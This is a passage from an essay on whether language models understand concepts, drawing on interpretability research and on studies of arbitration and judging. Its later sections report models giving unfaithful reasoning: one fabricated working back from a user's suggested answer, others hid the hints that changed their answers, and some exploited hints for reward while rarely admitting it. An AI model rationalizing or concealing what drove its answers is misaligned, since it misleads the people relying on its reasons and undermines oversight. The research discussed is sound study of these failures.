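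Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures to incoherence as well as misconceptions. Incoherence fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their own examples. It fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly, because R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, almost never contradicted itself but misclassified nearly as many of other people's examples as GPT-4o did. R1's own examples may have been easy to classify. Otherwise, R1 had a consistent idea of each concept that was wrong or at least differed from the experts' labels.

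The researchers also tried an automatic method that works for any subject. A model answers a question from a standard benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and marks its own answers in a separate step. It also marks versions of the answers in which it has deliberately put a subtle error. About 31% of the marks were wrong. In one case, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when marking, it rejected that answer.

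According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this method gives a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that rejects a good answer has misunderstood the concept when marking, and that the method doesn't count cases where a model accepts a bad answer. But this counts every wrong rejection as a misunderstanding, even if it is only a slip. A tired examiner can mark a correct answer wrong and still understand the subject.

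### Would people do better?

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They report a qualitative impression that the tasks are not too hard, and support it with examples they selected to show mistakes people typically wouldn't make.

Some of the tasks look hard for people. One kind of game theory problem requires constructing a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that has exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse). Someone could know exactly what Pareto optimality is and still get this wrong on the first attempt, especially without paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory problem that required constructing an example, but each model was given at most nine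 such problems, one per concept.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but it misclassified 31% of the Reddit posts. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend hides her phone and never talks about herself. Psychologists could reasonably disagree about whether he shows naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. A majority of three settled the official answer, so some of the models' errors on these posts may be minority opinions.

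There is also good evidence that people can state principles they can't apply. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur describes students who could all recite Newton's third law, that two bodies push on each other with equal force. When asked about a heavy truck hitting a light car, many firmly believed that the truck exerted the larger force. A correct definition therefore didn't show that these students understood the law. But their mistake supports the rest of the argument, because many students make the same one, and a teacher who knows about it can detect it with the truck question alone.

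Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that defining a concept correctly is too weak a test of understanding. In a simulation, they also required a number of correct classifications for a model to pass, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But they measured later performance by whether the model got ten further questions all right, a strict standard that someone who is right 95% of the time would meet only about 60% of the time.

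The missing comparison with people would be fairly easy to make. If people who could define the 32 concepts got 5% of the same classifications wrong, the models' 27% error rate would be strong evidence of a gap between defining and using concepts that people don't have. If people got 25% wrong, they would have much the same gap, and the case for calling it Potemkin understanding would rest on stranger errors, such as GPT-4o's failed rhymes. Even those errors may not show misunderstanding, because a model that answers directly has no draft to correct, whereas a poet can cross out a word that doesn't rhyme before anyone sees it.

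Reasoning models write a draft before they answer. All seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and only R1 was a reasoning model, so the failure rates may not apply to the systems that lawyers use in late 2026. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) offers indirect evidence about later models, including GPT-5. The researchers gave models stories that test whether a reader can keep track of what a character believes. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such stories made an earlier GPT model fail. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A character who can't see inside will expect chocolate, but the model gave the same answer even when the bag was transparent. Because Ullman's stories might now be in the training data, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles.

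Reasoning models did consistently better on the altered stories, where a changed detail reverses the answer. A model that had only learned the usual story should fail on these. De Haan and colleagues cautiously interpret the improvement as greater reliability in finding the right solution, rather than a new way of reasoning about minds. Someone who thinks of understanding as a dependable ability would see greater reliability as part of the understanding that was missing.

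The scores of the latest legal models don't show whether the problem persists, because they don't distinguish errors on rules the model couldn't state from errors on rules it could state but failed to apply.

### Good explanations without good results

A model can also do something well and explain it badly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, studied two engineering tasks. Compiler optimization means choosing how software translates a program into machine instructions so that the program runs faster. Hyperparameter tuning means choosing the settings that control how a neural network trains. In both, measurements show whether a change worked, so a persuasive explanation can't hide a failure.

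The study distinguishes an explanation that hangs together from one that is grounded, meaning that the cause it names matches what the measurements show, and it scores successful action separately. It also defines how much the available measurements leave hidden:

Gap(C, O) = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

Here H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes C, and I(O; C) is how much the observations O reduce it. A gap of 0 means the observations fully determine the causes, and a gap of 1 means they give no information about them. In the job with the larger gap, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanation. In the job with the smaller gap, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both jobs.

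The total swing of 61 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 33 to 91, so its size is uncertain. Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that the visibility of the causes produced the swing. People also show both patterns. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and a coach can see what is wrong with a kick without being able to kick any better. Still, reviewers of professional work depend on taking a clear explanation as a sign of competence, and the result undermines that habit. The problem is worse in arbitration than in engineering, because engineers can detect a bad choice of compiler settings by measuring how fast the program runs, but there is no similar test for whether a well-explained award is wrong.

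### Rating the news

Concepts such as ABAB have definite rules, but much of an arbitrator's work is weighing things that no rule ranks. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on a task of that sort, deciding whether a news outlet is reliable. They gave the models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages without defining "reliable", then compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate outlets by written criteria.

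The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate about the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets of the center or left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so a respectable conservative paper's vocabulary can resemble a conspiracy site's. They don't interpret the pattern as a political preference.

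When the models were given only the news sites' web addresses, without the homepages, their scores on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini, so they hardly needed the homepages. Someone who knows the press well can also rate *The Economist* from its name, and that doesn't show that she misunderstands reliability. An arbitrator, though, has to decide on the evidence in the file. If a large contractor had a reputation for padding its bills, a model might reject its claim whatever the invoices showed.

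To compare models with people, the researchers had 50 volunteers without relevant training and software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate Italian news sites using the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave an overall verdict. On the 27 sites both groups could assess, the agents rejected every outlet NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also many it considers reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

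The agents and the volunteers both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave high priority to whether an outlet discloses its owners, which professional fact-checkers also consider. The volunteers rarely chose that criterion and paid more attention to emotional language and writing quality.

Loru and colleagues conclude that models substitute statistical association for judgment, which results in epistemia. One of them goes further in Scientific American, writing that models often match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The experiment doesn't establish this. Loru and colleagues say that when the volunteers put accuracy first, this probably reflects deliberation about content, but they attribute the same choice by the agents to associations between words. Since the behavior is the same, the difference between the explanations has to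 come from prior beliefs about people and models. The criteria suggest that it was mostly the volunteers who judged a site by how it sounded.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some raters saw a label saying the comments came from a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The label has no bearing on whether an argument is valid, but it biased people's ratings more than the models'. If sensitivity to irrelevant cues is a sign of simulated judgment, the people in this study showed more of that sign than the models did.

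### Precedent and sympathy

In law, too, models can be less sensitive than people to things that officially don't matter. Two law professors, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They prepared four versions of the file, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to the defendant, but the researchers detected no response to the precedent. Law students in the same experiment responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

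In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, with little success. Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press account, reports that the model followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs.

The result held up in a second experiment with a newer model. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes this follow-up, Posner and Saran's "Silicon Formalism", which compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Both had to decide which state's law applied to a lawsuit over an accident in which a passenger was hurt while a friend was driving. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule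 or a standard. A rule might select the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might select the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

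A perfect score means more when a model applies a legal rule than when it applies a legal standard. Lawyers use standards where they want a judge to weigh different considerations. Scoring that counts every judge who weighs them differently as mistaken assumes that only one answer is right.

Posner doubts that the model's consistency is a strength. Since law students also apply the law rigidly, he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models learn the formal reasoning in published opinions, which he calls the official story of law, but have no access to the motives and institutional pressures that also shape decisions. Posner and Saran had left open whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge than the humans, because the answer depends on what judging is for.

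The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds. People don't want law students as judges because students lack experience and nobody has appointed them. Neither fact shows that a student who follows a precedent has misunderstood it. The judges' sympathy is also hard to present as deeper legal understanding. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character, though a judge who thought character was legally relevant to the appeal could have said so.

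A better defense of the judges is that they may have found the precedent too weak to follow. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their case as weak, and knowing how much weight a precedent deserves is part of understanding law. A judge who read it, found it unpersuasive and set it aside may have understood more than a student who followed it just because it was there. The experiment can't distinguish this judge from one who never considered it.

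Consistency matters to the contractor because he doesn't want the owner's circumstances to affect whether she has to pay him, even if she is a retired teacher who spent her savings on the building. A model that ignores those circumstances shows part of what understanding the law involves, which is separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) nevertheless argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers, even for the narrower job of deciding what a term in a contract or statute means. That job often requires understanding the term's purpose, and the war crimes experiment was not designed to test whether a model can do that.

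A test of that would keep the rule fixed and change whether its purpose applies. Suppose the owner had emailed the contractor, "Go ahead with the extra work for $40,000", but nobody had signed a change order. The contract's formal requirement would still be unmet, but the clause exists to protect owners from surprise bills, and this owner knew the price and agreed to it in writing. Or suppose the owner had signed a change order with the price left blank, which looks more like compliance but gives her much less protection. An arbitrator who understands the clause would see that both cases are harder than the original, even if she decided them by its wording. The war crimes files varied only the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was, so a model that understood the purpose of precedent and one that merely matched the case to it could have given the same answers.

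## What happens inside the model, and whether its stated reasons are its reasons

The contractor can't look inside the model that drafted his award, but researchers partly can. They can record every number the network calculates while it processes the contractor's file, change some of those numbers, and see how the draft award changes. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which calculations produce a model's answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the field's findings justify crediting models with some kinds of understanding. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they think of understanding as grasping connections. They look for connections between different descriptions of one thing, between things and the facts about them, and between many facts and the rule that unites them.

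### Features and steering

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, the activity of its units is a list of numbers that give the position of a point in a space, as latitude and longitude do on a map. In a large model, this space has thousands of dimensions. According to the leading hypothesis, training makes some directions in the space meaningful. If one direction stands for furriness, a sentence about a cat puts the point much farther along it than a sentence about a mortgage does. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

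A model can have many more features than units, because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions and any one text involves only a few features. As a result, each unit contributes to many features, and looking at units one by one reveals little. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it. Sparse autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical accidents, so a plausible label isn't enough to show that the model uses the feature.

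In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's models. Among millions of features, they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text about the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, whereas a feature for bridges in general would have responded as strongly to others.

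To test whether a feature affects what the model writes, researchers set the feature's value by hand and watch the output, a method called steering. Anthropic held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model turned every conversation toward the bridge. When a user asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Someone can accept all this and still deny that the model has a concept of the bridge. Any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, because the world is part of what makes text predictable. Similarly, the number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, even though the tree has no concept of age.

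Beckmann and Queloz reply that the model uses its feature, whereas a tree doesn't use its rings. They follow philosophers who hold that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the system's behavior toward that thing and helps explain why the behavior succeeds. They also reply that concepts allow for mistakes, while tree rings don't. Here they draw on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that training gives internal states a function, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to track the bridge is in error when it responds to something else. The steered model's description of itself was such an error.

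These replies don't quite show that a model has a concept. The metal strip in an old thermostat also tracks temperature, controls the furnace and can malfunction, but it lacks the connections between ideas that a person has. Someone who knows what a bridge is, for example, also knows that it spans something and can collapse. Models have some connections of this sort. A cat feature, for instance, activates features for mammals and fur. To find out whether a model has a concept of a change order, a researcher could look for a feature that responds to "change order", to the British term "variation" and to a plain description of a signed instruction for extra work. The researcher could then check whether this feature activates features for price and consent, and whether steering it changes the model's conclusions about who has to pay.

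### A game board inside the model

Beckmann and Queloz's second kind of understanding is a grasp of how things stand in the world. This includes storing facts. For example, a layer's connections can link the Golden Gate Bridge feature to features for San Francisco and 1937, so that activating the first activates the others. It also includes keeping track of facts that change, which is harder, and the best evidence for that comes from a board game.

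In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A single move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

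The model might have managed this by learning which moves tend to follow which. To see whether it kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, small programs that learn to read one fact from a network's activity. The simplest kind calculates

w · x + b

where x is the list of activity values, w is a direction and b is a fixed adjustment. A positive result means that the fact holds. Simple probes did badly at telling whether a square held a black or a white disc. More complicated probes got the error rate as low as 1.7%, but a skeptic could say that the board was only implicit in the activity. The jet stream is implicit in a climate model in the same way, and nobody would say that a climate model understands jet streams.

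Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) answered much of this doubt by asking instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could then read nearly the whole board correctly with simple probes. Both teams also altered the model's internal record of particular discs. The model then made moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record.

An arbitrator has to keep a similar record of whether the owner asked for the work, withdrew the request or later approved it. Othello is easier to track, because it has only 64 squares with three possible states each and every move is public. Even there, Nanda's team found that the model's internal board seemed to matter less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were then good enough.

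### From memorized answers to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz reserve their highest tier for a grasp of principles. Their main example is arithmetic on a loop, like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a very small network to do this arithmetic on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113.

At first, the network memorized the sums in its training set. It soon got all of them right but did poorly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

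When Nanda and his colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it treated each number as an angle. The number a becomes a turn of a/113 of a full circle, and to add two numbers the network combines two turns, using formulas from school trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A turn of more than a full circle ends up where a smaller turn would have, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every possible answer c a score of

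cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the speed at which the circle turns. The right answer always scores 1. At k = 1, though, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 13's score of 1. The network solves this by adding up scores from five circles with different speeds. At a speed of 40, for example, 14 would score only −0.61.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different points in training to measure the rule and the memorized answers separately. The rule was forming gradually while performance on unseen sums was still poor. A training penalty for large connection strengths eventually removed the memorized answers, which took up more of the network than the rule did. The networks grokked only when training included such a penalty.

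Block's machine could never make this change, because it has only its table. If understanding is seeing what unites many facts, there is a good case that the small network understands this kind of addition. But that case covers only one task, and the circuit, the set of connected parts that does the calculation, stops developing when training ends. The circuits that researchers have found in commercial models do jobs such as comparing two numbers or completing a name that appeared earlier in the text. Deciding whether a signed order with a blank price serves the purpose of the clause is much less like trigonometry than any of these jobs.

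### Rules and shortcuts together

A commercial model also faces less pressure to simplify than the small network did. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it has room to keep memorized passages, crude shortcuts and real rules, and it uses them at the same time with little central control. They compare its answers to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely confer.

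*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, produced several of its answers. The researchers built a more readable copy of the network with 30 million features, traced which features activated which others, and tested the results by intervening in the original model. In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model had both worked out the answer in two steps and associated the two cities.

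Their medical cases come closer to professional judgment. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, became active although the word didn't appear in the prompt. The model chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

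In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's question was about chest pain. This was a good question because chest pain helps to distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the model's features for loss of blood flow, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. A doctor reading the model's answers in both cases would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

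A model can also have the right rule and fail to follow it. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which researchers found a circuit that correctly handled the logic of syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Other circuits responded to whether the sentences sounded true and could overwhelm the logic circuit, so the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with odd premises. A model might therefore reject a contractor's sound but unusual argument. Competing mechanisms might also explain GPT-4o's failed rhymes.

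People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and that they try to bring many cases under a few principles. They conclude that a long run of good answers is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, because the model's answers could come from principles or from many separate shortcuts. This seems right if the answers are the only evidence. In principle, investigating the network could show which produced them, but Lindsey and colleagues report a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover a small part of what the model did. An arbitration association couldn't yet order such an investigation for every award.

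### Adding one way and explaining another

The contractor sees the award's reasons but not the model's features and circuits. Those reasons are a faithful explanation only if they report what produced the result. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and tracing how it got 95. One group of features estimated the total at near 92. Another computed from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the total had to end in 5. Together, they gave 95.

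The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it isn't what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them from texts by people who carry the 1, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted the network's connections, and nothing forced the two to match.

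The false account does no harm here, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to prove that the answer is 95. Another of their examples is more worrying. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its internal activity showed that it had started from the user's answer and divided by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its final answer.

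The honest calculation and the rationalization look alike in writing. If the owner's lawyer had written in her statement that claims like this one always fail, a model might have started from that conclusion and then produced the analysis of the clause to support it.

### What a model is able to put into words

A model's account of itself may sometimes reflect how it works. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can both put into words and reason with. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can use.

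To find these representations, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects what the model goes on to write, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is the activity at the chosen layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, and E is the average. Because of the averaging, J captures what a state generally disposes the model to say and leaves out how the model uses that state in one text. Applying J to the activity at a given moment gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

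When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In its summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Claude lost its higher-order cognitive functions. In the experiment most relevant to stated reasons, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved on uninterrupted tasks, and removing the new representations mostly undid the improvement. So what a model would say about its reasons can be one of the causes of what it does.

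But most of a model's processing lies outside this set, and the model can't report it. That may include the trick Claude 3.5 Haiku used with the last digits of 36 and 59, though its addition was studied separately. Gurnee and colleagues call their method approximate, and it mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single token. They also studied their own company's models, though with some outside scrutiny from two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the research changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything, so someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept all their results and still doubt that the models understand.

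### How often models mention what swayed them

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied this test to two reasoning models, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training taught models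 to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted a model's rate better than its size did. For hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user, the rate was 53.9%.

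These percentages depend on how the answers are graded. In related work, Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about what the user believes, agreement between graders fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A figure such as 53.9% is therefore rough, but the 50-point gap between the best and worst models is probably too large for grading alone to explain.

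Using a keyword count, Young found that models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it, but final answers may omit the hint simply because they are summaries. The count also can't distinguish text that attributes the answer to the hint from text that mentions the hint but presents the answer as independently checked. Under either explanation, the gap matters more for an award than the overall rates do, because an award is a final answer. Parties who receive only the award see the part of the model's text that is least likely to mention what influenced it.

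The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for cases where models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether the contractor's invoice came before the owner's email, and yes again when asked whether the email came first. At least one of the two arguments must be a rationalization or a mistake. Models that reason in writing did better on these tests, though not perfectly.

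*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports an objection from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who argue that such tests measure consistency between outputs, not what goes on inside the model. The objection has more force when a model passes the hint test than when it fails. A model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else that led to its answer. But if the answer changed and the model didn't mention the hint, it left out a real cause, because the researchers changed only the hint.

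### People who explain choices they didn't make

People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition.

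In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time, they defended a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

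The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment may have been in a similar position, since the defendant's character affected their decisions but didn't appear in their written reasons. It would therefore be unfair to reject a model's award because its stated reasons might not be the real ones while accepting a human's award without asking the same question.

None of the shoppers mentioned position, but that rate isn't comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%, because nobody had pointed position out to them before they chose, whereas the hints were in the text that the models processed. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and hints and ask them to write down their reasoning. Models are also easier to test repeatedly. Researchers can run a model on the same file a hundred times and change a single detail, while an arbitrator can't decide a case again without remembering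 it.

### Checking the reasons in an award

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from how they justify it. A chemist might get an idea from a dream, and other chemists would still judge it by experiments. Floridi and colleagues use this distinction to argue against language models, which they say generate candidate explanations but don't test them. But someone else can do the testing, and for an award much of it is straightforward. The contractor's lawyer can check whether the contract contains the clause, whether the file contains a written order, whether the draft addresses the argument about the owner's request, and whether the result follows. None of these checks depends on how the model produced the text, just as anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 by carrying the 1.

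Lawyers have long accepted that human judges may work out their stated reasons after reaching a decision. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he often decided cases by a hunch and worked out the reasoning for the written opinion afterwards. If the opinion is sound, it still shows the losing party why the law supports the result, which is a large part of what people want from reasons.

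The check has to compare the award with the case file, because an award can be consistent and still rest on an invented fact, as the written steps for the cosine did. The check also works best where the law allows only one result. Suppose the owner had paid for two earlier oral orders and refused to pay for a third. It would be a close question whether she had given up her right to insist on written orders, and a competent writer could justify an award either way. Both versions would pass every check, so a reader could not tell from the reasons whether the model preferred one because of the evidence or because the owner's lawyer wrote more confidently. The contractor would then have a strong interest in a faithful explanation, because something he never had a chance to dispute may have decided his claim.

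The arbitrator could look for such influences by running the model on the file many times with the lawyer's confident sentences toned down, or with the parties' names swapped. If the contractor won in 30 of 100 drafts with the original wording and 60 of 100 with the toned-down wording, the wording mattered, whatever reasons appeared in the drafts. This method detects only influences that someone thinks to test for.

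Another approach is to make the stated reasons produce the result. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, which calculates the answer. For the contractor's claim, the program might state that a claim for extra work fails unless there was a written order or the owner waived the requirement for one. The program would be a true record of how the facts led to the outcome. But the model would still have to decide whether two earlier payments meant the owner had waived the requirement, and its explanation of that decision might again be a rationalization.

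## When a model's advice deserves belief

Suppose that before the contractor brought his claim, his lawyer had given the file to a model, which predicted that he would lose. The contractor could believe this prediction even if the model's stated reasons weren't what produced it. But if the model doesn't understand building contracts, it is less clear why he should.

### Teaching what you don't believe

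Robert Audi and other philosophers have held that people can't pass on knowledge they don't have. If your neighbor doesn't know that the road is closed, you can't come to know it just because he says so. On this view, nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting the output of a model that has none.

Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes in full Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, which concerns a devout fourth-grade teacher called Stella. Stella believes in creationism purely on faith, but she recognizes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books and preparing careful notes, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to learn a fact that Stella doesn't know, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes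 that listeners learn from a speaker's words, which can be reliable whatever the speaker believes.

Paul Faulkner replies that the children's knowledge comes from the biologists whose work Stella's lesson draws on. On his version of the principle, someone in the chain has to know the fact, but not necessarily the last speaker. People could then learn a great deal from models, which often restate what knowledgeable people have written. This version wouldn't cover the forecast, because nobody had considered the contractor's file before the model processed it.

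Carter and Nickel answer Faulkner with an example in which people pass on a claim that none of them believes. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence contradicts a tenet of his faith. Two other physicists of the same faith repeat the experiment and recommend his paper for publication. None of the three believes that the particle exists, but a teacher, Stella, teaches the result and her students seem to learn it.

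These cases are better evidence that a source doesn't need belief than that it doesn't need understanding, since Stella could answer a child's question about fossils and the physicists knew how to run the experiment. In another of Carter and Nickel's examples, Rupert has laryngitis, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats the technician's instructions. Ian doesn't understand them, but Rupert uses them to fix his router. A defender of Audi's view can say that Ian only relayed a message, as an answering machine would, and that Rupert really learned from the technician.

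A model may lack Stella's understanding, but unlike Ian, it composes sentences that no technician dictated to it. If its forecasts are reliable, the explanation therefore has to lie in the network and its training.

Audi also objects that Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false. The children can safely believe her only if they have reason to think the school requires the truth, and then they rely partly on what they know about the school. The contractor has a similar problem, because training can reward a model for answers that people like even when they are false. He needs evidence about how often the model's forecasts come true. If he relies on that evidence, he may not be learning from testimony in Audi's sense, but he can still learn from the forecasts, as people learn the temperature from a thermometer.

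### Speakers and thermometers

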